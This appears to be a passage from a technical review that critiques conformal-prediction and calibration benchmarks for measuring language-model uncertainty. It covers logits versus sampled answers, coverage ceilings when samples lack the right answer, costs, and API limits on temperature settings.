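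The paper also doesn't say how it converted a set size or an entropy into a confidence, so it is unclear what the three numbers measure. On MMLU, all three methods have an ECE of exactly 15.83%, which would be unlikely if each produced its own confidences. One possible explanation is that each method was used only to group answers into bins, and the confidence was always the model's highest probability. If the model was overconfident in every bin, the weighted gaps between confidence and accuracy would add up to the same total however the answers were grouped.

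If so, the lower ECE for conformal prediction might come from using fewer bins. Set size takes at most six values, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. The ECE would then be lower even if set size were no better at identifying mistakes.

### Fifty samples in place of logits

Ye and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using 50 sampled answers per question instead of logits. To test this substitution, they scored Qwen-72B both ways on MMLU. The test shows how well samples can replace logits within conformal prediction, but it doesn't compare the size of the prediction sets with how much the responses vary.

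| Model | Source of scores | Accuracy | Coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 samples | 81.75% | 90.41% | 1.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 samples | 62.99% | 89.98% | 3.05 |
| Qwen-72B | 50 samples | 70.29% | 90.54% | 2.43 |
| Qwen-72B | Logits | 73.55% | 93.34% | 2.33 |

For Qwen-72B, the logits gave slightly smaller sets and higher coverage, so the gap in set size would be wider at equal coverage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) likewise cautions that, in its own results, set size alone can't show which method is more efficient when coverage differs.

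Accuracy was also 3.3 points lower with samples. Random error in 50 samples should change the leading answer only when two or more options are nearly tied, and switching between those options should reduce accuracy very little. Something else, such as the sampling settings, probably contributed.

Ye and colleagues call the approximation high quality because the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.05. This measure compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M$, using the KL divergence:

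$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 nats, but the two methods can still differ substantially when the average is 0.05. For example, if one method gives two options 70% and 30% and the other gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.046 nats, although the methods favour different answers. Random error from 50 samples would produce an average of at most about 0.02 nats. Some of the remaining difference may come from the softmax function that Ye and colleagues applied to the frequencies to avoid zero probabilities.

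Sampling also loses information about unlikely options. An option with a probability of 2% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 samples. All the options that don't appear get the same score, so a prediction set has to include all of them or none. Logits would still rank them, which helps when the right answer is one the model gives a low probability.

This makes it hard to compare commercial models with open ones. GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate on MMLU than Gemma-7B (63.0% against 62.2%) but had larger prediction sets (3.05 against 2.72). Gemma's scores came from logits, so part of the difference in set size may be due to the method. Ye and colleagues describe the results for closed models as only an approximation.

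### UBench against both approaches

Wang and colleagues compared UBench, in which a model states its confidence in a supplied answer, with four other methods. These included the conformal method of Ye and colleagues and a method by Xiong and colleagues (2023) that asks for an answer and a stated confidence several times and combines the responses. The tests used three samples of 100 items from each of Cosmos QA and SWAG. Each cell of the table gives the average ECE in percent, first for Cosmos QA and then for SWAG.

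| Model | UBench | Conformal method | Five samples with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.50 / 5.82 | 31.75 / 32.88 | 19.76 / 44.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.24 / 30.26 | 31.68 / 36.51 | 52.11 / 52.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.72 / 18.78 | – | 19.06 / 43.86 |
| Qwen-turbo | 14.42 / 9.58 | – | 28.70 / 46.25 |
| Qwen-max | 12.51 / 18.53 | – | 21.09 / 57.39 |

UBench has the lowest ECE of the three in every case except GPT-3.5 on Cosmos QA. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 misunderstood the wrong answers and accepted them too confidently. But the sampling result in that case varied by 6.4 points between draws, so the exception could be due to chance.

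The larger problem is that the methods score different events. UBench measures confidence that a supplied answer is right, while the sampling method measures confidence that the model's own answer is right. A model that always reports 55% confidence can have an ECE of 5% on UBench, but if it gets 80% of its own answers right, its ECE on those answers is 25%. So the gap between 7.5% and 19.76% for Llama 3 8B doesn't show that UBench's way of asking for confidence is better.

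The conformal results are even harder to interpret. A prediction set doesn't give a confidence for a single answer, and Wang and colleagues don't say how they derived one. If they simply divided 1 by the set size, a model that was always right and always had sets of two would get an ECE of 50%, even though every set contained the right answer. They also don't say how many of the 100 items they used to compute the conformal threshold.

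The sampling method may have been at a disadvantage too, because Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001 for all the baselines. At that setting, a token whose logit is 0.01 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely, so the five responses should have been nearly identical. But in the paper's example from Mistral 7B, three responses to the same question don't all choose the same letter, so the low temperature may not have applied to that example.

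Another baseline, temperature scaling, seems to have been poorly fitted. It adjusts the softmax temperature on labelled examples to reduce calibration error, yet it left Llama 3 8B with an ECE of 62.37% on SWAG. Wang and colleagues searched for the best temperature between 0.001 and 5 in at most ten attempts and chose 4.72. A temperature that high flattens the probabilities and can give an accurate model very low confidence.

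The draws were also small for measuring ECE. If 100 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin contains only ten answers, so even a perfectly calibrated method will have an average ECE of about 10%. This penalises methods that use many levels of confidence. Wang and colleagues report that 77% of the averages differed significantly from UBench's, but you can't tell from that figure how many of the differences favoured UBench.

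Hobelsberger and colleagues test more fairly whether sampling improves stated confidence, because all of their methods rate the model's own answers. They compared a single confidence stated by Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct with their agreement-weighted score over five responses, which came from either separate runs or a single call. The table gives the ECE as a percentage.

| Dataset | One response | Five separate runs | Five responses in one call |
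|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 18.3 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| SQuAD | 12.4 | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| TriviaQA | 30.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 |
| GSM8K | 33.5 | 14.5 | 12.9 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated with five responses than with one. The ECE fell on every dataset, most of all on GSM8K. Part of that improvement may come from higher accuracy, which was 65% for one response and 78% for five separate runs. The study covers one small model and doesn't include conformal prediction.

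### What each method needs

The table compares the basic requirements of the methods. A conformal benchmark can get its scores from logits or samples, so it has two rows.

| Method | Calls per question | Labelled data | Logits | Free-text answers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response spread | Usually 5–20 | Only to test the score | Not needed | Yes, after grouping by meaning | None |
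| Conformal, from logits | 1 per prompt wording | Needed for the threshold | Needed | No, needs a fixed list of options | Average coverage |
| Conformal, from samples | 50 in Ye's tests | Needed for the threshold | Not needed | Not with the standard guarantee | Average coverage for fixed options |
| UBench | 1 per candidate answer | Needed to compute calibration error | Not needed | Can rate a supplied answer | None |

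An existing benchmark already has an answer key, so it needs no new labels. A company that wants to measure uncertainty on its own customers' questions could calculate response spread straight away, but it would need to label some questions before it could compute a conformal threshold. It would also need labels to find out whether a high spread predicts mistakes.

Sampling 50 answers to each of 10,000 questions produces 500,000 answers per model. Ye and colleagues limited this test to MMLU and one prompt wording to save money. Sampling for all five tasks with all three wordings would have taken 7.5 million answers per model. With logits, the full benchmark takes 150,000 passes through the model, without generating text. Using both LAC and APS adds almost no computation because they start from the same probabilities.

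OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page currently lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The estimates below assume 500 input tokens per call and either 200 or 2,000 output tokens, including any reasoning the model generates before it answers.

| Procedure for 10,000 questions | Calls | Cost with 200 output tokens | Cost with 2,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 10,000 | $150 | $1,050 |
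| Stated confidence in each of four options | 40,000 | $600 | $4,200 |
| Ten answers for response spread | 100,000 | $1,500 | $10,500 |
| Fifty answers for conformal scores | 500,000 | $7,500 | $52,500 |

The length of the reasoning can affect the cost almost as much as the number of samples. Reusing a stored prompt could reduce the input cost, but at these prices output makes up at least two thirds of the total. Where a provider allows it, generating several answers in one call, as Hobelsberger and colleagues did, would also avoid paying for the same prompt repeatedly.

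A conformal benchmark could also sample only ten answers per question, which would take a fifth of the computation. The coverage guarantee would still hold because it applies to any score, but the scores would be coarser and the sets would probably be larger. That would be acceptable for comparing models if every model had the same number of samples.

Free-text answers also have to be grouped by meaning. With ten answers, this takes 18 to 90 entailment checks per question if each pair needs a check in both directions, or 180,000 to 900,000 checks for 10,000 questions. A small entailment model can do them cheaply, but using a large commercial model as the judge could cost more than generating the answers.

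### What current models allow

Some of these procedures aren't available on leading commercial models. EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, lists temperature, the nucleus-sampling limit and log-probabilities as settings removed from GPT-6 Astra. LiteLLM, software for connecting to many providers, lists only a temperature restriction, which applies while reasoning is on. OpenAI lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no option to turn reasoning off, so that restriction would always apply. If these accounts are right, a researcher can't set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra or read its token probabilities.

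Anthropic has also restricted the sampling settings that developers can use. Developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 should set either the temperature or the nucleus-sampling limit, but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both settings. On Amazon's Bedrock service, setting a temperature seems to cause an error instead. In a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the coding tool Cursor confirm that the model no longer accepts a temperature. Newer Claude models may differ.

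Ignoring a requested temperature is worse for a benchmark than returning an error, because a researcher could request 0.3, receive answers sampled at the provider's default, and publish the result as a measurement at 0.3. Fixed settings also make response spread harder to compare between companies, because their models' defaults may differ in randomness. They affect UBench too, because its published results used a temperature close to zero. On a model with a fixed higher temperature, UBench's single response is one random draw.

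Open-weight models avoid these limits because researchers can run them on their own computers and read the logits. But if such a model reasons before it answers, the logits for the final letter depend on what it has just written. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the probability of B may be close to 100%, even if another run would have concluded C. The model's overall probability for an answer $y$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it could produce:

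$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Estimating this average takes several complete runs per question, so a conformal benchmark that uses logits loses most of its computational advantage for these models. It can keep that advantage by asking for the answer without any reasoning, but few people would use the models that way.

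## Can conformal guarantees be built on varied responses?

Conformal prediction can use scores computed from sampled answers, for both free-text and multiple-choice questions. The researcher samples several answers to each question and scores each one by how often it appears or how closely it resembles the others. The researcher then uses labelled questions to set a threshold, and the prediction set includes every sampled answer that passes it. But the samples for a free-text question may not include the right answer, in which case the prediction set will omit it at any threshold.

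### LofreeCP: frequency with two corrections

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, introduced LofreeCP for models that return only text. They first considered estimating each answer's probability from its frequency. In the worst case, where the true probability is 50%, an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes:

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{2 \times 0.01}\right)^2 = 9604 \text{ samples}$$

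One suggestion is to use fewer samples, such as 30, because conformal prediction only needs scores that rank the answers well. In a check on 2,000 TriviaQA questions with Llama 2 7B, answers that appeared more often in 20 samples also had higher average probabilities, computed from the model's logits.

With so few samples, many answers share the same frequency, and a threshold can't separate them. LofreeCP therefore adds two terms to the score of an answer $y$ to question $x$:

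$$s(x,y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2 S(y, y_{\text{top}})$$

Here $F$ is the answer's share of the samples, $H$ is the entropy of the samples divided by its maximum, and $S$ is the similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the most frequent answer. The most frequent answer has no similarity term. Su and colleagues choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ using a separate set of labelled questions.

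The entropy term distinguishes between equally frequent answers to different questions. Suppose that $\lambda_1$ is 0.5 and a model answers "Paris" six times out of ten. If the other answers are "Lyon" three times and "Marseille" once, "Paris" scores −0.41. If they are four different cities, it scores −0.33, which is worse. The similarity term distinguishes between equally frequent answers to the same question.

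To set the threshold, the researcher looks for the right answer among the samples for each calibration question. The question gets that answer's score, or infinity if the answer was not sampled, and the threshold is the usual quantile of these scores. For a new question, the prediction set contains the sampled answers that score below the threshold.

The infinite scores account for questions on which sampling failed. Suppose 15% of questions have no right answer among their samples and the accepted error rate is 20%. Out of every 100 questions, the threshold must then keep the right answer on 80 of the 85 where it was sampled, so coverage is still 80%. If the accepted error rate is 10%, the threshold is infinite because about 15% of the calibration scores are infinite. Every sampled answer then enters the set, but coverage is only 85%. The missing answers still count as covered in the coverage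 proof, because an infinite score passes an infinite threshold, but they aren't in the set that a user receives.

The table gives results for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA and on WebQuestions, a collection of questions people asked a search engine. The last column shows standard conformal prediction with logits, which also had coverage close to the target.

| Dataset | Target coverage | LofreeCP coverage | LofreeCP set size | Set size with logits |
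|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.1% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 70.3% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 55.2% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| WebQuestions | 65% | 65.1% | 5.33 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 55% | 55.1% | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 50.3% | 1.06 | 1.39 |

LofreeCP met its coverage targets and usually needed smaller sets than the method that uses logits. It needed larger sets at the 65% target on WebQuestions, but its coverage there was more even across set sizes. When Su and colleagues grouped the sets by size, LofreeCP's sets in the worst-covered group contained the right answer 61.1% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the method that uses logits.

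The coverage targets are low. At 65% coverage on WebQuestions, a user would receive about five answers per question, and the right one would be missing about a third of the time. At the 55% target on TriviaQA, the average set size was 0.66, so at least a third of the sets were empty. Higher targets are probably absent because sampling often failed to find the right answer.

### ConU: calibrating on right answers

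Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, first group the sampled answers by meaning. If there are $K$ groups, the uncertainty score of an answer $y$ is:

$$U(y) = 1 - \lambda F(y) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} S(y, y_c)\,F(y_c)$$

$F$ is now the share of samples in an answer's group, $y_c$ is one answer from group $c$, and $S$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers. An answer scores low if many samples agree with it or if it resembles the answers in large groups. For example, with the six Paris, three Lyon and one Marseille answers, $\lambda$ set to 0.5, and zero similarity between different cities, Paris scores 0.60, Lyon 0.80 and Marseille 0.93. With a threshold of 0.85, the prediction set would contain Paris and Lyon.

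For each calibration question, ConU finds the samples that match the recorded answer and uses the closest match's score to compute the threshold. This requires at least one right answer among the samples for every calibration question, and the guarantee assumes the same for every test question. A user can't check that assumption for a new question.

Wang and colleagues report that ConU met its coverage target at various error rates in tests of seven models on TriviaQA, CoQA and two sets of medical exam questions. The guarantee behind these results applies only to questions with at least one correct sample. If 15% of questions have no correct sample and the target is 90%, ConU would keep a correct answer for about 90% of the rest, so its coverage over all questions would be about 77%. LofreeCP could reach 85% with the same samples only by keeping all of them.

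A question-level version of the ConU score can also predict mistakes without a threshold. Its average AUROC over five models was 0.822 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.817 for the degree score and 0.769 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, its average was 0.753, slightly below the degree score's 0.755. Because the ConU score is only a little better than existing scores at detecting errors, ConU's main addition is the prediction set.

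### Why coverage has a ceiling

The limit on coverage follows from a simple product. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions with a right answer among the samples, and let $r$ be the share of those questions on which the threshold keeps a right answer. Then:

$$\text{coverage} = \pi \times r \le \pi$$

If 15% of questions have no correct answer among the sampled responses, coverage can't exceed 85%, whichever score or threshold the researcher uses. Multiple-choice benchmarks avoid this problem because the correct answer is always among the options.

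Ye and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they extended their conformal benchmark to free-text answers. With 20 samples per TriviaQA question, the models' coverage ranged from 76.5% to 88.9%, below the 90% target.

A later test of LofreeCP, in *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), shows the ceiling more directly. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, coverage stayed between 64.0% and 64.9% as the target rose from 68% to 75%, and the average set stayed at about 3.1 answers. This would happen if only about 65% of the questions had a correct answer among their samples, because the threshold would then be infinite at every one of these targets and raising the target would change nothing.

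Taking more samples slowly raises the share of questions for which at least one sample is right. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often sampling failed to produce a right answer on TriviaQA. The table shows the failure rates for two sizes of Llama 3.1. Of the three grading rules, two accept an answer if its similarity to the recorded answer exceeds a cutoff, and the third uses an entailment model.

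| Model | Grading rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 8B | Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 8B | Entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 70B | Entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

If the smaller model had the same chance of success on every question, quadrupling the samples would cut the 17.8% failure rate to about 0.1%. The rate fell only to 10.7%, so the model must almost never answer many of the questions correctly. Some of these failures are probably the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, where every sample gives the same wrong answer. Conformal prediction can't fix such errors, because none of the samples it chooses from is correct.

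The ceiling also depends heavily on the grading rule. With 20 samples from the 8B model, it is 99.6% under the loosest rule in the table but 89.3% under entailment, so a 90% target is impossible under entailment. The loosest rule may also accept wrong answers that are similar to the right one. Coverage figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same grading rule.

### Splitting the error in two

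Instead of assuming that sampling always succeeds, MiRD estimates how often it fails. It separates the failure rate $p_{\text{fail}}$ from the selection error $p_{\text{sel}}$, the share of the remaining questions on which the threshold removes every right answer:

$$\text{overall error} = p_{\text{fail}} + (1-p_{\text{fail}})\,p_{\text{sel}}$$

If sampling failed on $f$ of $n$ calibration questions, MiRD's estimated upper limit on the failure rate is $(f+1)/(n+1)$. With 150 failures in 1,000 questions, this is 15.1%. Averaged over many possible calibration sets, this estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true failure rate.

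Hu and colleagues present their limit as tighter than standard confidence bounds, but it is tighter because it guarantees less. In their TriviaQA experiments, they used 4,000 of the 8,000 questions for calibration. With that many questions and a true failure rate of 10.7%, the observed rate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, while MiRD's correction adds only about 0.02 points. The limit would be too low for nearly half of all calibration sets, whereas a standard confidence bound is designed to be too low only rarely.

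In the second stage, MiRD computes a threshold from all the calibration questions, including those on which sampling failed. An answer's uncertainty is one minus its group's share of the samples, and a question with no right sample gets the maximum score of 1. If $\alpha$ is the error rate accepted in this stage, the combined limit is:

$$\text{overall error} \le \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fail}}$$

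With 20 samples and entailment grading, MiRD's limit on the failure rate is 4.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. To keep the overall error within 10%, a researcher would need to set $\alpha$ at about 5.7%. No $\alpha$ would be low enough for the 8B model, because its failure rate is already 10.7%.

The theory behind the second stage assumes that the calibration scores are exchangeable with the scores of right answers on new questions where sampling succeeded. This assumption cannot hold exactly under this scoring rule, because a right answer that appears at least once in five samples scores at most 0.8, while failed calibration questions score 1. Hu and colleagues point out that these added scores of 1 can only raise the threshold, which makes the method more conservative.

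The combined limit is also looser than necessary. Giving failed questions the maximum score has essentially the same effect as LofreeCP's infinite score, so the threshold already allows for them. If sampling fails less often than the accepted error rate $\alpha$, the overall error should stay close to $\alpha$, with no need to add the failure rate. For the 70B model with $\alpha$ at 10%, MiRD's formula allows an overall error of about 14%, whereas the LofreeCP argument would give about 10%. If sampling fails more often than $\alpha$, the threshold becomes 1, every sample stays in the set, and the overall error equals the failure rate.

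In the TriviaQA tests, MiRD's overall error stayed below its limit for all eight models. Its sets were larger than ConU's because its threshold was higher. Hu and colleagues regard the extra size as useful because, with Vicuna 7B, set size differed more between hard and easy questions for MiRD than for ConU.

### Coverage when models lack the answer

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* shows how low the ceiling on coverage can be for harder questions. Its procedure has a model restate or clarify each question in five ways, samples ten answers to each version, and groups the 50 answers by meaning. The ceiling is matchability, the share of questions whose recorded answer matches one of the groups.

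The study tested three models on six datasets with a coverage target of 90%. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equaled matchability to three decimal places. The table shows four of the datasets. Each cell gives the coverage, which is also the ceiling, followed by the average number of groups in the set.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% / 1.82 | 81.1% / 2.27 | 67.8% / 1.74 |
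| OpenNQ | 70.0% / 1.20 | 73.3% / 1.61 | 55.6% / 1.51 |
| PopQA | 53.3% / 1.74 | 48.7% / 3.57 | 37.3% / 1.94 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% / 1.77 | 34.0% / 2.31 | 20.7% / 1.66 |

Coverage equals the ceiling in all these cases, so the threshold never removed a right answer. It probably removed very few wrong ones too, because the procedure keeps nearly everything when it can't reach its target. The set size is then little more than a count of the different meanings in the samples, a simple measure of response spread to which calibration has added almost nothing.

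Under the study's automatic matching rules, a larger model raised matchability over all six datasets only a little, from 61.1% with Qwen3 8B to 66.0% with Qwen3 32B. On SimpleQA, the larger model reached only 36.6%.

One response is to promise coverage only on questions the model is likely to be able to answer. The study trains a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples will contain the right answer. It then calibrates on the questions that pass. If $\rho$ is the share of those questions on which the classifier is wrong, coverage among them satisfies:

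$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1-\rho$$

If the target is 90% and the classifier is wrong about 20% of the questions it passes, coverage would be between 70% and 80%. In 78 evaluations that used the classifier, coverage averaged 74% on the questions it passed and 65% on all questions. Much of this gain comes from leaving out hard questions, and 74% is still well short of 90%.

Another approach is to let the set include an "abstain" label, which counts as correct if the right answer isn't among the samples. A second detector, which sees the sampled answers, added this label to 46% of the sets, and coverage then averaged 92.4%. But a procedure that kept every answer and always added the label would reach 100% coverage, so this figure means little without the abstention rate. Only 57% of the labels the detector added were on questions with no correct sample.

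### Can these sets rank models?

COPU removes the ceiling on a benchmark by sampling five answers, discarding duplicates, and adding the recorded answer if it is missing. It then feeds each candidate back to the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, which requires logits. A user with a new question couldn't add the right answer because it is unknown, so COPU is better suited to comparing models than to giving users a guarantee.

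The table gives COPU's average set sizes at a 10% error rate. Coverage was between 87% and 97%.

| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.48 | 2.87 | 2.00 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.98 | 2.72 | 1.47 | 4.19 |
| MPT-7B | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Yi-6B | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.88 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.88 |

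There are reasons to doubt Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the two Llama models are more uncertain than the others, although the differences are large. Falcon-7B and Mistral 7B have almost identical set sizes on all four datasets, even though Falcon was far less accurate in the multiple-choice benchmark by Ye and colleagues. On TriviaQA, Falcon's sets averaged 1.02 answers and contained the right one 90% of the time, which would be remarkable for such a weak model. One possible cause is that multiplying token probabilities favours the short recorded answers over the longer ones a model tends to write.

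Another problem is that COPU's printed formula applies softmax, which normally takes logits, to the candidates' probabilities. If one of six candidates has a probability of 1 and the others 0, the certain answer scores only 0.35. If there are just two candidates and both are extremely improbable, each scores about 0.5. The score therefore depends more on the number of distinct candidates than on which one the model prefers, and set size may be a poor measure of the model's confidence.

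In *TECP* (Xu and Lu, 2025), the size of the prediction sets barely differed between models. The method samples ten answers and scores each by its total token entropy. Xu and Lu describe it as working without logits, but it requires the model's token probabilities. They also drop every question for which none of the sampled answers is correct. At a 10% error rate, the average set contained between 8.95 and 9.02 of the ten answers for all six models on both TriviaQA and CoQA. At 50% it contained about five answers, and at 90% about one. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters had nearly the same set sizes.

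Xu and Lu take the similarity as a sign that conformal prediction is model-agnostic. A simpler explanation is that their set size doesn't measure the model. At a 10% error rate, the threshold accepts 90% of the right answers in the calibration set. If token entropy barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the threshold also accepts about 90% of the wrong ones, so about nine answers out of ten remain. Xu and Lu also permit calibrating on all sampled answers, right or wrong, which would keep nine out of ten on average for any model and any score.

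Set sizes from different studies can't be pooled either, because they count different things. If all ten answers to the question about France's capital passed the threshold, TECP would count ten answers, LofreeCP five distinct texts, and the matchability procedure three meanings, since three of those texts mean Paris. The studies also differ in the number of samples and in whether they drop questions on which sampling failed. An average over methods with and without logits would mix these differences with any effect of the logits.

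Even within one study, set size alone can rank models in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 E4B had smaller sets than Qwen3 8B, at 1.66 groups against 1.77, so it would rank as more certain. But its sets contained the right answer on only 20.7% of questions, compared with 36.7% for Qwen. Zhang and Bates's measure adds a penalty of $1/\lambda$ for each missed answer to the set size, which reverses the order. Since $\lambda$ is at most 1, Gemma's extra misses add at least 0.16 per question, more than the 0.11 difference in set size.

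Ranking models fairly by set size would require a coverage target that every model can reach. On PopQA, that target could be no higher than 37%, Gemma's ceiling, and few users would want sets that miss the right answer on most questions. On questions this hard, the ceilings separate the models more clearly than set size does. But they measure how often a model gives the right answer at least once in 50 attempts, which is closer to accuracy than to uncertainty.
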